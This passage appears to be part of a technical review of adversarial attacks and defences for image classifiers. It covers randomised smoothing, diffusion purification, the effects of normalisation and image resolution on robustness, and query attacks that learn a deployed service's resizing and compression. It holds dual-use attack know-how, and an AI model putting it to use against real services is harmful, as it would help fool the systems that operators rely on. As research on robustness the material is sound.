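| Majority vote over many draws | sign(x) | 84.1% | 59.4% | 50% |

The defence seems to help at first, because a larger share of correct answers survives the attack. Retraining restores some clean accuracy but loses part of this gain, and voting loses the rest. Gao and colleagues prove that this trade-off always holds in their setting. As retraining moves the decision boundary towards its best position, the classifier more often gives the same answer as the undefended one, and the share of correct answers that survive falls.

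The last column is further evidence against the defence. Accuracy under attack never rises above 50%, so the apparent gain comes entirely from misclassifying more clean inputs. With a smaller budget of 0.5, the defence would lower accuracy under attack from 69% to 64% after retraining.

Gao and colleagues also tested the argument on images by applying up to six BaRT transformations to the inputs of an Imagenette classifier. They attacked the classifier with 200 steps of PGD at ε = 8/255, before and after fine-tuning it on transformed images. Fine-tuning raised clean accuracy above 90%, and the attack then succeeded nearly every time. Much of the robustness disappeared before clean accuracy recovered, so stopping the fine-tuning early would not have preserved it.

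The results of a second experiment, on CIFAR-10, were more mixed. The defence was Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ, and the attack targeted one chosen label, using 100 steps with 20 draws per step.

| | σ = 0.12 | σ = 0.25 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy before fine-tuning | 23.4% | 14.7% | 12.3% | 10.1% |
| Clean accuracy after | 83.6% | 77.9% | 71.1% | 56.7% |
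| Attack success before fine-tuning | 52.1% | 1.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Attack success after | 63.1% | 29.5% | 18.1% | 12.3% |

Attacks succeeded more often after fine-tuning, as the argument predicts. But before fine-tuning, the network at σ = 0.5 was barely more accurate than guessing among ten classes, so the robustness it lost had no practical value. After fine-tuning, attacks still succeeded much less often at high noise levels than at low ones, so some protection remained, though it came with lower clean accuracy.

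The one-number example cannot show this kind of gain because its classifier is linear. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) prove in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* that voting over noisy copies does not change a two-class linear classifier. An image network has a curved decision boundary, and voting can smooth out thin regions where the network gives the wrong answer.

In the blog post *Can stochastic pre-processing defenses protect your models?*, Gao, Shumailov and colleagues accept that random pre-processing makes black-box attacks harder, particularly for an attacker who can send only a few queries. They found no evidence that it works against white-box attacks, except in the case of randomised smoothing.

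### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to many copies of an image, classifies each copy and returns the most common label. The network usually trains on noisy images so that it can recognise them. Suppose it gives the top class with probability p_A and the runner-up with probability p_B. Cohen and colleagues prove that no perturbation with an ℓ2 length below

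R = (σ / 2) · (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

can change the result of the vote. The function Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a position on the standard normal curve. For example, it turns 0.9 into 1.28 and 0.1 into −1.28. With σ = 0.5, p_A = 0.9 and p_B = 0.1, the radius is 0.25 × 2.56, or about 0.64.

The proof depends on overlap. The noisy copies of an image x form a cloud centred on x, and an attack moves the centre by δ. The two clouds overlap, and the network's answers in the overlap are the same whichever cloud a copy came from. In the worst case, all the network's errors lie in the direction of the attack, beyond a flat boundary at right angles to δ. With two classes, the probability of the right answer is then still

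Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − ‖δ‖₂ / σ)

In the example, this falls from 0.9 to 0.5 when ‖δ‖₂ reaches 0.64, so the right answer keeps its majority under any shorter perturbation. The proof holds for any network, so a stronger attack cannot break the guarantee. In practice, the defender has to estimate p_A and p_B from a finite number of noisy copies, which leaves a small chance of certifying an image wrongly.

On ImageNet, Cohen and colleagues certified 49% of images as correctly classified at a radius of 0.5, using a network with 67% clean accuracy. They certified 37% at a radius of 1, with 57% clean accuracy, and 12% at a radius of 3, with 44% clean accuracy.

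The guarantee is much weaker under an ℓ∞ budget. A perturbation of length 0.64 spread evenly over a 224×224 colour image changes each value by less than half an 8-bit level. On a CIFAR-10 image, it would change each value by about three levels, compared with the usual budget of eight.

Random resizing by itself gives no such guarantee. It can turn a clean image into 12,528 pictures and an attacked image into another 12,528, and the two sets may have no picture in common. A network could then classify all the clean pictures correctly and all the attacked ones wrongly. Dropout inside the network gives no guarantee either. Its masks are random, but every sub-network still receives the attacked image, and the attack could change all of their predictions.

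Random pixel removal is an intermediate case. If the mask removes every value that the attacker changed, the network receives the same input as it would without the attack. At a drop rate of 90%, this happens with probability 0.9ᵏ when the attacker changes k colour values. If the network gives the right label on 90% of masks, changing four values can lower that share by at most 34 points, to 56%, so the majority vote cannot change. With five values the bound falls to 49%, and the majority vote is no longer guaranteed to stay the same. Under an ℓ∞ budget the attacker can change all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image, and the chance of removing them all is practically zero.

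Defenders can combine dropout or random resizing with smoothing. The smoothing theorem holds even when the network itself is random, so adding Gaussian noise before such a network still gives a guarantee, which comes from the noise and not from the dropout or resizing.

### Diffusion purification

DiffPure, which Nie and colleagues introduced in 2022, adds noise to an image and then removes it with a diffusion model, a network trained to turn noise into realistic pictures. The aim is to remove the adversarial perturbation along with the noise. Gao and colleagues reviewed its evaluation and found it too weak, because the attack used only 100 steps with 20 to 30 draws each and did not look for adversarial images that would count as realistic under the diffusion model itself. They could not run a stronger attack, since even one batch of eight CIFAR-10 images took several hours. They also argue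 that perfect purification would leave the classifier no more robust than it was without the defence. This is a less convincing reason to doubt DiffPure's results than the weak attack, because a purifier that removed perturbations would change the classifier's answers on attacked images but not on clean ones. Gao and colleagues themselves recommend that future defences aim for this behaviour.

### Defences from 2025 and 2026

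In *DRIFT*, Guesmi and Shafique (2025) observe that EOT works because different transformations give similar gradients. They place four small trainable filters in front of a fixed classifier and train them to make the gradients through different filters as dissimilar as possible. On ImageNet, a ResNet with DRIFT had 84.7% clean accuracy and 74.3% under AutoAttack at ε = 4/255. DiffPure had 67.0% in the same test. But the attacker in this comparison did not know that any defence was present, so the results are little evidence of how well DRIFT resists an informed attacker.

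Guesmi and Shafique also report gains against BPDA and EOT, but their theoretical argument covers only perturbations built on one filter and transferred to the others. An attacker who knows all four filters can compute all four gradients exactly and add them. If the gradients are equally long and at right angles to each other, and the network is roughly linear, moving along their sum raises the loss through each filter by half as much as an attack on that filter alone with the same ℓ2 budget. Doubling the budget would make up the difference. Dissimilar gradients may therefore provide some protection, but even in this ideal case they would not stop an attack on all the filters together.

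Lao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Test-Time Defense Against Adversarial Attacks via Stochastic Resonance of Latent Ensembles*, average a network's internal features over small shifts of the image. If gᵢ shifts the image, φ computes the features and Aᵢ shifts the features back into line, the network uses

φ̂(x) = (1/N) Σᵢ Aᵢ(φ(gᵢ(x)))

This form of the method uses every shift of up to d pixels in each direction, which gives nine shifts when d = 1 and 25 when d = 2. Because the shifts are the same every time, it is not random, and an attacker can compute its exact gradient.

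The test used an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network whose accuracy under 100-step PGD was 46.4%. The method raised this to 55.2% when the attacker did not know about it and to 52.4% when the attacker computed gradients through every shift. Clean accuracy hardly changed. The six-point gain against an informed attacker is plausible because the original network had real robustness and the method adds no noise to its gradients.

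Lao and colleagues report 49.8% accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with 44.1% for the original network, but only for an attacker unaware of the shifts. Running AutoAttack through all the shifts would be a better test and could show a smaller gain.

Oscillatory predictive learning, from September 2026, has the highest reported accuracy of the three, at 76.1% under 100-step PGD with five draws per step. That is a stronger test than an attack that ignores the randomness, but it is far from conclusive. The tuned defence of Sitawarin and colleagues kept 70.8% accuracy under PGD with EOT, but an attack with a better loss function, momentum and more than a thousand steps reduced it to 6.3%.

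## Do normalisation and image resolution change robustness?

Nearly every image classifier normalises its pixel values and works at a chosen image size, even when neither step is meant as a defence. Pixel normalisation mostly affects how people measure robustness, because it changes the units of the perturbation budget. Batch normalisation, which applies a similar operation between the network's layers, can change what the network learns, and so can image resolution.

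### Pixel normalisation and the budget

For each colour channel, normalisation computes

z = (x − μ) / σ

where x is the raw pixel value on a 0 to 1 scale, and μ and σ are the channel's mean and standard deviation over the training set. By the chain rule, the loss J then has the gradient

∇ₓJ = (1/σ) · ∇_z J

Dividing by the standard deviation σ never changes the gradient's sign, because σ is positive. FGSM uses only the sign, so it takes the same step in raw pixels as it would without the division. Suppose the gradient for a normalised red value is 0.02. With σ = 0.229, the gradient for the raw value is 0.087. An attacker who moves the raw value by 8/255 raises the loss by about 0.0027, whichever gradient we use for the calculation. An ℓ2 attack also depends on the relative sizes of the gradients, but the division barely changes these because the three ImageNet standard deviations (0.229,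 0.224 and 0.225) differ by about 2%.

An engineer can remove the normalisation step from a trained network without changing the classifier, by adjusting the first layer's weights and biases. If a first-layer unit computes wz + b from the normalised pixel z = (x − μ)/σ, it can compute the same value from the raw pixel x as (w/σ)x + (b − wμ/σ). Apart from differences in how the network pads the image's edges, the two versions give the same outputs and so have the same adversarial examples. Pixel normalisation therefore gives a trained network no protection.

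Normalisation can still appear to protect a network if the experimenter makes the error described earlier and applies a raw-pixel budget to normalised values. The table also gives the correctly converted budget for the red channel on ImageNet.

| Where the attacker adds the perturbation | ε | Largest change on the 8-bit scale |
|---|---|---|
| Raw pixels, 0 to 1 | 0.031 | 8 |
| After normalisation, converted budget | 0.137 | 8 |
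| After normalisation, unconverted budget | 0.031 | 1.8 |

The standard deviation for CIFAR-10 is about 0.25, so forgetting to convert the budget to normalised units reduces a budget of 8/255 to about 2/255. The adversarially trained network in the InfoDrop study was about 35 points more accurate at 2/255 than at 8/255, so this mistake could overstate robust accuracy by that much.

### Input scaling during training

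Normalisation can still affect robustness by changing which weights the network learns. The network trains on the scaled inputs, so scaling makes some patterns easier to use than others. The effect should be largest with ZCA whitening, which rescales an image along its directions of variation so that all have the same variance.

Suppose overall brightness has a standard deviation of 0.25 across the training images, and a faint pattern has a standard deviation of 0.01. Whitening multiplies brightness by 4 and the faint pattern by 100. If the network then puts equal weight on both, a change of a given size in the faint pattern moves the output 25 times as far as the same change in brightness. Whitening could therefore make a network easier to fool, but only if the trained network puts substantial weight on faint patterns.

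In *Improving Back-Propagation by Adding an Adversarial Gradient*, Nøkland (2015) varied pre-processing, dropout and adversarial training together on CIFAR-10, which researchers rarely do. He compared ZCA whitening with normalisation by the mean and standard deviation. For each, he trained networks with and without dropout, and with and without adversarial training, which replaced every training image with an FGSM example. The table gives clean test error, averaged over five runs, for a network with three convolutional and two fully connected layers.

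| Training | ZCA whitening | Simple normalisation |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 14.50% | 15.65% |
| Dropout | 12.97% | 15.95% |
| Adversarial | 13.62% | 17.09% |
| Adversarial with dropout | 12.55% | 16.00% |

With whitening, dropout lowered the error by 1.5 points and adversarial training lowered it by 0.9. With simple normalisation, dropout made little difference and adversarial training raised the error by 1.4 points. In a fully connected network with simple normalisation, both methods lowered the error slightly. Testing dropout with only one kind of pre-processing could easily have led to the wrong general conclusion about its effect on clean accuracy.

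Nøkland did not attack any of the CIFAR-10 networks, so this experiment doesn't show how pre-processing and dropout combine to affect robustness. He chose the size of the training perturbations to give the best clean accuracy. For the convolutional network, he used a size of 0.01 under both kinds of pre-processing, but he added the perturbation to the processed input, so the same size probably meant different changes to the raw pixels.

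His only robustness test used MNIST and did not include dropout or compare pre-processing methods. He generated FGSM examples at ε = 0.25 on one ordinarily trained network and tested them on others. A second ordinarily trained network misclassified 22% of them, and an adversarially trained one misclassified 4%. Because the examples were made in one step and transferred from another network, these results are weak evidence about resistance to a white-box attack.

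### Batch normalisation in ordinary training

Batch normalisation rescales the output h of a unit inside the network:

h̃ = γ · (h − m) / √(s² + c) + β

During training, m and s² are the unit's mean and variance over the current batch of images. The network learns γ and β, and c is a small constant that prevents division by zero. When making predictions, the network normally replaces m and s² with averages stored during training. The operation then multiplies each output by one fixed number and adds another, so an attacker can easily differentiate it. Engineers often fold it into the preceding convolutional layer without changing the classifier. As with pixel normalisation, any effect on robustness has to come from training.

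Galloway, Golubeva and colleagues (2019), in *Batch Normalization is a Cause of Adversarial Vulnerability*, tested for such an effect by training networks with and without batch normalisation. They used mainly VGG networks because these predate batch normalisation and work without it. They also trained a WideResNet with a special initialisation that let them remove every batch normalisation layer except one before the classifier. The table shows accuracy on clean images and under 20-step PGD. SVHN is a set of photographs of house numbers, and the number after "VGG" gives the layer count.

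| Data set and network | Clean, without | Clean, with | PGD, without | PGD, with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN, VGG8 | 92.6% | 94.5% | 27.1% | 10% |
| CIFAR-10, VGG8 | 87.9% | 88.7% | 52.9% | 35.7% |
| CIFAR-10, VGG13 | 91.7% | 93.0% | 40.3% | 28.5% |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet | 94.6% | 95.9% | 20.3% | 14.9% |

Batch normalisation raised clean accuracy by one or two points and lowered robust accuracy by 5 to 17 points. These differences are many times larger than the variation between training runs. Doubling the number of PGD steps against a VGG16 changed its accuracy by less than half a point, so the attack was not obviously too short.

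The absolute figures look high for undefended networks because the perturbation budget was small. Galloway and colleagues set ε to 0.03 after normalising CIFAR-10 values to run from −2 to 2, which is about 1.9 on the 8-bit scale. Both networks faced the same budget, so the comparison between them is fair, but the figures are not comparable with results at 8/255.

Galloway and colleagues found the same pattern in published ImageNet networks. Under a still smaller perturbation budget, batch normalisation lowered the top-five accuracy of four VGG networks by 8.5 to 11 percentage points. The versions with and without batch normalisation use the same dropout. In Su and colleagues' comparison of published networks, the older ones with heavy dropout and no batch normalisation were harder to fool. Galloway and colleagues' result suggests that the missing batch normalisation accounts for some of that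 difference.

Benz, Zhang and Kweon (2020), in *Batch Normalization Increases Adversarial Vulnerability and Decreases Adversarial Transferability*, confirmed the effect with a perturbation budget of 1/255. A ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10 had 49.3% accuracy under PGD without batch normalisation and 36.4% with it. On ImageNet, the same architecture had 2.2% without it and 0.5% with it. Removing batch normalisation is therefore not a defence by itself, since ordinarily trained ImageNet networks misclassify nearly every image with or without it, even at this small budget.

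### Why might it make networks easier to fool?

Galloway and colleagues suggest that batch normalisation discards information about distances. It forces every unit to have the same mean and variance over a batch, which removes differences in scale that could separate a clear example from an ambiguous one. They also cite earlier theoretical work showing that stacked batch normalisation layers make gradients grow exponentially with depth at the start of training.

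A newer proof concerns the Lipschitz constant, the largest ratio between a change in a network's output and the change in its input that caused it. Soleymani, Daneshmand and colleagues (2026), in *On Lipschitz Explosion in Deep Neural Networks with Normalization*, show that for a network of m layers with batch normalisation this constant can be at least

C · e^(γm), with C and γ positive

even if no layer's weights can stretch an input. (This γ is unrelated to the learned scale above.) The proof uses two batches of inputs that are almost identical. In one, some features are exact combinations of others, and in the other, a tiny change breaks this dependence. Each normalisation rescales the features to a fixed size and can enlarge the difference slightly. If every layer enlarged it by 20%, for example, 20 layers would enlarge it 38 times.

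This is a worst case, in which the weights are chosen to produce the growth. The proof also assumes that the normalisation is recomputed for each batch, while a deployed network usually uses stored averages. Soleymani and colleagues tested the idea by adding random noise to MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10 images. Noise that introduced new patterns lowered accuracy much more than equally strong noise made from the image's existing patterns. This agrees with the theory, but random noise is a much weaker test than an attack.

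Benz and colleagues explain the effect through the features that a network learns. With two classes labelled y = +1 and y = −1, a feature f is useful if y · f(x) is positive on average, and robust if that average stays positive under the worst perturbation the attacker is allowed. A feature that averages +1 for one class and −1 for the other is robust to an attacker who can shift it by 0.5. A feature that averages +0.1 and −0.1 is also useful on clean images, but the same attacker can reverse its sign. Benz and colleagues argue that batch normalisation makes networks rely more on useful features that are not robust, which would explain why clean accuracy rises while robust accuracy falls.

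Their evidence includes training runs on data sets with mostly non-robust features, which were hard to learn without batch normalisation. They also compared the loss gradient at each image with the gradient at a slightly altered copy. Throughout training, the two gradients were less similar in networks with batch normalisation. Uneven gradients might weaken an attack, an effect called gradient masking, but that would make these networks look more robust than they are, so it cannot explain their lower robust accuracy.

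*Towards an Adversarially Robust Normalization Approach* (Awais, Shamshad and Bae, 2020) attributes the extra vulnerability of networks with batch normalisation to the layers' stored averages. These averages come from clean training images, and they no longer fit when adversarial images shift the distribution of the values entering each layer. When the researchers computed the averages from the batch being classified instead, the extra vulnerability disappeared. This is hard to do in practice, because a service may receive one image at a time, and one user's images would affect another's results. Awais and colleagues therefore propose RobustNorm, a modified layer that they report is more robust and keeps the benefits of batch normalisation.

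Explanations based on batches or stored averages can't account for the vulnerability of networks that use other kinds of normalisation. Layer, group and instance normalisation compute their statistics separately for each image, over all of a layer's units, groups of channels and single channels respectively. When Benz and colleagues attacked VGG16 networks on CIFAR-10 with an ℓ2 budget of 0.25, accuracy was 34.0% without normalisation, 28.6% with batch normalisation, 28.9% with layer, 26.7% with group and 13.4% with instance normalisation. Stored averages may add to the vulnerability, but they can't be the whole cause. The explanation based on features fits these results better, although it leaves unclear exactly how normalisation favours the non-robust ones.

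Some recent work tries to keep batch normalisation while reducing its harm to robustness. *Toward Reliable Machine Unlearning* (2025) reports that removing batch normalisation made networks more robust but noticeably lowered test accuracy and made training harder. It instead treats each convolution and the batch normalisation after it as one operation and limits how far that operation can stretch an input. *Admissibility of Stein Shrinkage for Batch Normalization* (2025) investigates better estimates of the mean and variance when an attacker has perturbed the data.

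### Batch normalisation in adversarial training

Adversarial training can use only adversarial images, as Mądry and colleagues did, or a mixture of adversarial and clean ones. *Intriguing properties of adversarial training at scale* (Xie and Yuille, 2019) found that batch normalisation can make the mixed version much less effective. Xie and Yuille trained a ResNet-152 on ImageNet at ε = 16/255 and tested it with 2,000 steps of PGD aimed at a random wrong label.

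| Training images | Normalisation | Accuracy under PGD |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial only | Batch | 39.2% |
| Clean and adversarial | Batch, shared | 20.9% |
| Clean and adversarial | Batch, separate for each kind | 38.3% |
| Clean and adversarial | Group | 39.0% |

Xie and Yuille suggest that clean and adversarial images produce such different activations that a single mean and variance fits neither. The two separate sets of layers did learn substantially different means and variances. Group normalisation avoids the problem because it does not average across images, and it also gave higher clean accuracy (67.5%) than training on adversarial images alone (62.3%).

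Xie and Yuille also trained a network with shared batch normalisation and an extra loss that encourages similar logits for the clean and attacked versions of an image. Its accuracy was 48.8% under 10-step PGD but 23.0% under 2,000 steps, so the short attack alone would have overstated its robustness.

With separate batch normalisation, the operator has to choose which normalisation set to use without knowing whether an image is adversarial. With the clean set, the network's accuracy on clean images was 79.3%, about the same as an ordinary network's. With the adversarial set, the network was robust, but its clean accuracy was 64.4%. Reporting the clean accuracy from one set alongside the robust accuracy from the other would be misleading, because neither set gives both.

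Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Removing Batch Normalization Boosts Adversarial Training*, avoided this choice by using a ResNet without batch normalisation. They trained it on an equal mixture of clean and adversarial ImageNet images at ε = 8/255. The table gives results for ResNet-50 under a fast version of AutoAttack that runs only its two PGD-based attacks.

| Training | Clean | 20-step PGD | Fast AutoAttack |
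|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed, with batch normalisation | 59.28% | 13.57% | 6.23% |
| TRADES, with batch normalisation | 49.25% | 14.80% | 6.66% |
| Mixed, without batch normalisation | 74.06% | 22.45% | 9.36% |

The gain in clean accuracy is large, but the gain in robust accuracy falls from nearly nine points under PGD to about three under the stronger attack, and even the best network fails on more than 90% of images. In a smaller ResNet-26, the gain under the stronger attack was 1.3 points, still well above the variation between three training runs.

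We can't attribute all of this to removing batch normalisation, because the replacement network also standardises its weights to keep training stable. Xie and Yuille also found that networks trained on mixed images with shared batch normalisation withstood strong attacks at ε = 8/255. They attributed this to clean and adversarial images being more alike at smaller budgets. On CIFAR-10, Benz and colleagues found that batch normalisation had little influence under adversarial training. The evidence for a large effect on robustness therefore comes mainly from training on mixed images with a large budget.

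### Why larger images might be easier to attack

Goodfellow and colleagues' linear argument for FGSM says that a fixed change to each input shifts a weighted sum by an amount proportional to the number of inputs, d. That assumes the average weight stays the same size. Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2018), in *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension*, point out that it normally doesn't. Engineers give units with more inputs smaller starting weights, so that the outputs stay in a reasonable range. The weights have a variance of about 1/d and a typical size of 1/√d, so an ℓ∞ attacker can shift the sum by about

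ε · d · (1/√d) = ε√d

By this formula, the attacker's effect is seven times as large on a 224×224 image as on a 32×32 one.

Simon-Gabriel and colleagues prove that the same scaling holds for deep convolutional networks, almost regardless of their layout. The proof assumes that the weights are random and independent, as they are before training, that each unit's activation function switches off half its inputs, and that every pixel connects to the output in the same way. It does not cover residual connections, and it assumes that an ℓ2 budget grows with √d, so that the typical change per pixel stays the same. If the total ℓ2 budget is fixed, the predicted effect of an attack does not grow with image size.

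A different argument blames the images instead of the weights. Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality*, restate a theorem by Shafahi and colleagues about images with n values between 0 and 1. If a class has a probability density of at most U, and the classifier assigns that class less than half of all possible images, then a random member of the class is either misclassified already or has an adversarial example within ℓ2 distance ε, with probability at least

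1 − U · e^(−πε²) / (2πε)

If the members of a class were spread evenly over all possible 64×64 colour images, U would be 1. A typical change of 0.01 per value gives an ℓ2 distance of about 1.1, and the formula would then give a probability of at least 99.7%. This probability approaches 100% at higher resolutions.

Photographs are different, because neighbouring pixels are strongly correlated. A random grid of colours almost never looks like a pumpkin seed, so the images of a class occupy a tiny part of the space and their density is very high. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues estimated the volume of each class by fitting a box around its images. For pictures of vegetable seeds at 64×64, the average volume was about e^(−1.82n), which makes U at least e^(22,000). The formula then gives a negative number, which is uninformative. The volumes shrank even faster at higher resolutions. These estimates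 rely on tens of thousands of altered copies of a few hundred originals, but they would have to be wrong by an enormous factor for the formula to give a useful result.

Simon-Gabriel and colleagues make the same objection and add that higher resolution should intuitively help a classifier. Their argument avoids this objection because it depends only on the network's weights, but those weights change during training.

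### Copied pixels and weight decay

To test whether the effect persists after training, they enlarged CIFAR-10 images to as much as 256×256 by copying each pixel into a block, and trained a separate network for each of four sizes. After ordinary training, the gradients still grew with √d and larger images were easier to attack. PGD training weakened this relationship and, when strong enough, removed it, so that networks for all four sizes had the same trade-offs between accuracy and vulnerability.

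Copied pixels carry no new information, so a network could average each block of copies and classify the original small image, but ordinary training does little to favour that solution. Suppose two copies of a pixel with value a have starting weights of 0.6 and −0.4. They contribute 0.2a to the sum on clean images, but an attacker who can change each pixel by up to ε can shift the sum by 1.0ε by moving the copies in opposite directions. In a linear model trained without weight decay, the difference between the two weights never changes, because the copies always have the same value and their weights receive the same updates. Weight decay shrinks that difference. If both weights were 0.1, the copies would still contribute 0.2a, but the attacker could shift the sum by only 0.2ε.

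Galloway and colleagues' results agree with this. They enlarged MNIST digits from 28 pixels across to as many as 112. In a linear model, accuracy under FGSM at ε = 0.1 fell to a third of its original value at 56 pixels and a tenth at 84. When they adjusted weight decay for the image size, accuracy stayed within 4% of the original at every size. They concluded that vulnerability is not inherently related to input dimension, and pointed out that batch normalisation was a confounder in Simon-Gabriel and colleagues' experiments.

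They then trained a small fully connected network with two hidden layers and attacked it with a 100-step iterative attack at the same ε.

| Width in pixels | Plain | Batch normalisation | Weight decay | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 28 | 66.7% | 22.9% | – | – |
| 56 | 53.2% | 8.6% | 87.9% | 66.2% |
| 84 | 47.6% | 6.1% | 87.9% | 65.1% |

Weight decay more than offset the effect of the larger input and lowered clean accuracy by only about one point. Without weight decay, a single layer of batch normalisation reduced robust accuracy by more than 40 points at every input size. But MNIST is an easy case and copied pixels are perfectly correlated, so the experiment does not show what happens when larger images contain real extra detail.

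### Measurements on real images

Simon-Gabriel and colleagues also tested images with real detail, taking about 80,000 ImageNet pictures in 12 classes at 256×256 and shrinking them to smaller sizes. After ordinary training, vulnerability still grew with image size. But with PGD training, the full-size images gave much better combinations of accuracy and robustness than the shrunken ones. The extra detail helped, provided that training also penalised sensitivity to small changes.

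Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues ran a broader comparison in 2026, using three sets of photographs or generated images at four sizes. They trained four architectures at each size, with and without defences, and searched for the smallest perturbation that would make each network misclassify an image. For the most robust networks, the mean squared change needed to do this for 90% of correctly classified images was about 6 to more than 20 times smaller at 400 pixels than at 64.

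The table shows their ResNet-50 results for food images, converted to more familiar units. The second and third columns give the typical change per value on the 8-bit scale. The last column gives the adversarially trained network's total ℓ2 distance on the 0 to 1 scale.

| Width in pixels | Per value, ordinary training | Per value, adversarial training | ℓ2 distance, adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
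| 64 | 0.94 | 4.5 | 2.0 |
| 128 | 0.56 | 3.1 | 2.7 |
| 256 | 0.37 | 2.4 | 4.1 |
| 400 | 0.33 | 1.9 | 5.2 |

The network for the largest images is more than twice as easy to fool as the one for the smallest when the perturbation is measured per value, but more than twice as hard to fool when it is measured by total ℓ2 distance, so a fixed ℓ2 budget would have reversed the ranking. Both measures are valid, but per-value change is closer to how visible a perturbation is. Per-value robustness also falls by much less than the factor of 6.25 that the √d argument predicts over this range. *Towards Understanding Adversarial Examples Systematically* (2019) likewise found that robustness generally fell as images grew, although very small images were also less robust under most attacks.

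The adversarial training in this comparison may have exaggerated the effect of resolution. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues stopped each training attack as soon as it fooled the network, instead of training at a fixed strength, so networks that were easier to fool at the start trained on smaller perturbations. This probably weakened the training of the networks for large images. When Simon-Gabriel and colleagues trained with a range of fixed strengths at every image size and compared the best trade-offs, the larger images did better.

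## What does pre-processing do to attacks on deployed systems?

Most of the attackers described so far had the network's weights, or could alter an image that was already the right size for the network. Someone attacking a deployed service usually has to upload an image file without knowing how the service will resize or compress it, and sees only the label returned. Pre-processing can obstruct such an attacker, but it can also create a new weakness. Some resizing software uses so few of the original pixels that an attacker can make an image that turns into a different picture when resized.

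### Attacks that see only labels

An attacker who sees only labels can use a decision-based attack, such as the boundary attack described earlier. HopSkipJump, a more efficient version, chooses the direction of each step by sending B slightly altered copies of the current image and computing

g = (1/B) Σ φ_b u_b

where u_b is the random change to copy b, and φ_b is +1 if the service mislabels that copy and −1 if it does not. Changes that help the attack add up in this average, and the rest largely cancel.

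Pre-processing may discard part of each trial change before it reaches the network. Suppose a service shrinks images from 1,024 pixels across to 224 by nearest-neighbour resizing, which copies only about one pixel in 21. About 95% of each random change then falls on pixels that are ignored. The labels don't depend on those pixels, so the average contains only noise there, and the attack adds that noise to the image. Rounding or JPEG compression can remove a small change entirely.

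Sitawarin, Tramèr and Carlini (2023), in *Preprocessors Matter! Realistic Decision-Based Attacks on Machine Learning Systems*, measured how pre-processing affects attacks on a ResNet-18 trained on ImageNet. The table gives the average ℓ2 length of the perturbation that HopSkipJump needed to cause any wrong label, with pixel values from 0 to 1. A larger number means a weaker attack.

| Pre-processing | Attacker unaware of it | Attacker who knows it |
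|---|---|---|
| None | 3.6 | – |
| Centre crop, 256 to 224 pixels | 4.2 | 3.6 |
| Nearest-neighbour resize, 1,024 to 224 | 16.5 | 3.7 |
| Bilinear resize, 1,024 to 224 | 25.5 | 6.0 |
| Bicubic resize, 1,024 to 224 | 20.6 | 4.5 |
| Rounding to 4 bits | 9.7 | 3.1 |
| JPEG, quality 60 | 9.2 | 1.5 |
| Learned compression (Hyperprior) | 25.1 | 15.8 |

With bilinear resizing, the attack that was unaware of the pre-processing needed a perturbation seven times as large as it did against the network alone. In a test with another attack, QEBA, the perturbation stopped shrinking after about 10,000 queries, and the unaware version never matched the informed one.

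However, much of the sevenfold increase comes from the size of the image. A 1,024-pixel image has about 21 times as many values as a 224-pixel one, so the same change to every value gives an ℓ2 length 4.6 times as great. Nearest-neighbour resizing increased the length by almost exactly that factor, while the typical change per value stayed at about 2.4 levels on the 8-bit scale. Bilinear resizing raised the typical change only to 3.7 levels. Rounding and JPEG do not change the image size, so their increases of about 2.6 times are a fairer measure of how much pre-processing obstructs an attacker who is unaware of it.

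### Attacks that account for the pipeline

An attacker who knows how a service crops and resizes can send images that are already 224 pixels across, which reach the network unchanged. After finding a small adversarial image z′, the attacker needs the smallest change to the large photograph x that makes it shrink to z′. Resizing is linear, so one can write it as multiplication by a matrix M, and the answer is

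x′ = x + M⁺(z′ − Mx)

where M⁺ is the pseudo-inverse of M, which gives the shortest change that produces a required result.

This doesn't work for rounding or JPEG, because the service rounds or compresses whatever the attacker sends. The attacker can instead apply the same operation to each trial copy before sending it, to find out which change will reach the network. The attacker then uses that change in the average, and a differentiable approximation of the operation maps the result back to the original pixels, much as in BPDA.

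When the attacker knew the pre-processing pipeline, cropping and nearest-neighbour resizing gave almost no protection. Bilinear and bicubic resizing still gave a little, because each new pixel mixes several old ones and changing them all takes a larger ℓ2 perturbation. With JPEG compression, the informed attacker needed less than half the perturbation that worked on the network without pre-processing, probably because compression enlarges changes that just cross a rounding threshold. This advantage was less consistent when the attacker wanted a particular wrong label. HopSkipJump then needed a perturbation of 25.1 with JPEG and 32.2 without it, but QEBA needed 21.0 with JPEG and 19.1 without it.

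Learned compression seems to hold up better, at 15.8, but this probably reflects the limits of this query attack, since BPDA reduced a ResNet-50 behind Hyperprior to almost zero accuracy in Räber and colleagues' white-box tests.

Real services usually chain several operations. Sitawarin and colleagues shrank images from 1,024 to 256 pixels, cropped them to 224, and then either rounded them to 8 bits or compressed them with JPEG at quality 60. To produce a chosen label, the informed version of QEBA needed changes averaging 97.9 in length with rounding and 153.7 with JPEG, compared with 19.1 for the bare network. Much of that difference arises because the larger images contain more values. The typical change per value was about 14 levels with rounding and 22 with JPEG, compared with 13 for the bare network. By that measure, the chain with JPEG gave some protection and the one with rounding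 gave almost none.

### Learning the pipeline from queries

An attacker can use trial and error to find out how a service pre-processes images. The attacker first finds two images that differ by one level in one pixel but receive different labels, which takes about 40 queries. Both images are so close to the decision boundary that almost any further change is likely to flip one of the labels if it reaches the network.

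The attacker then guesses an operation and alters both images in ways that this operation would erase. For example, to test whether the service keeps only the central 224 pixels, the attacker changes only the border. Neither label can change if the guess is right, but one of them probably will if the service uses the border. Repeating the test a few times makes a false match unlikely. The attacker can narrow down the crop size by binary search, because changes outside the kept area never have any effect.

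Sitawarin and colleagues tried this on ImageNet classifiers hosted by Hugging Face, a model-sharing platform. They could check the answers against the settings published there. The table gives the average number of queries.

| What the attacker has to find | Queries |
|---|---|
| Resizing to any size from 200 to 800 pixels | 632 |
| Resizing, if the service uses a common size and method | 49 |
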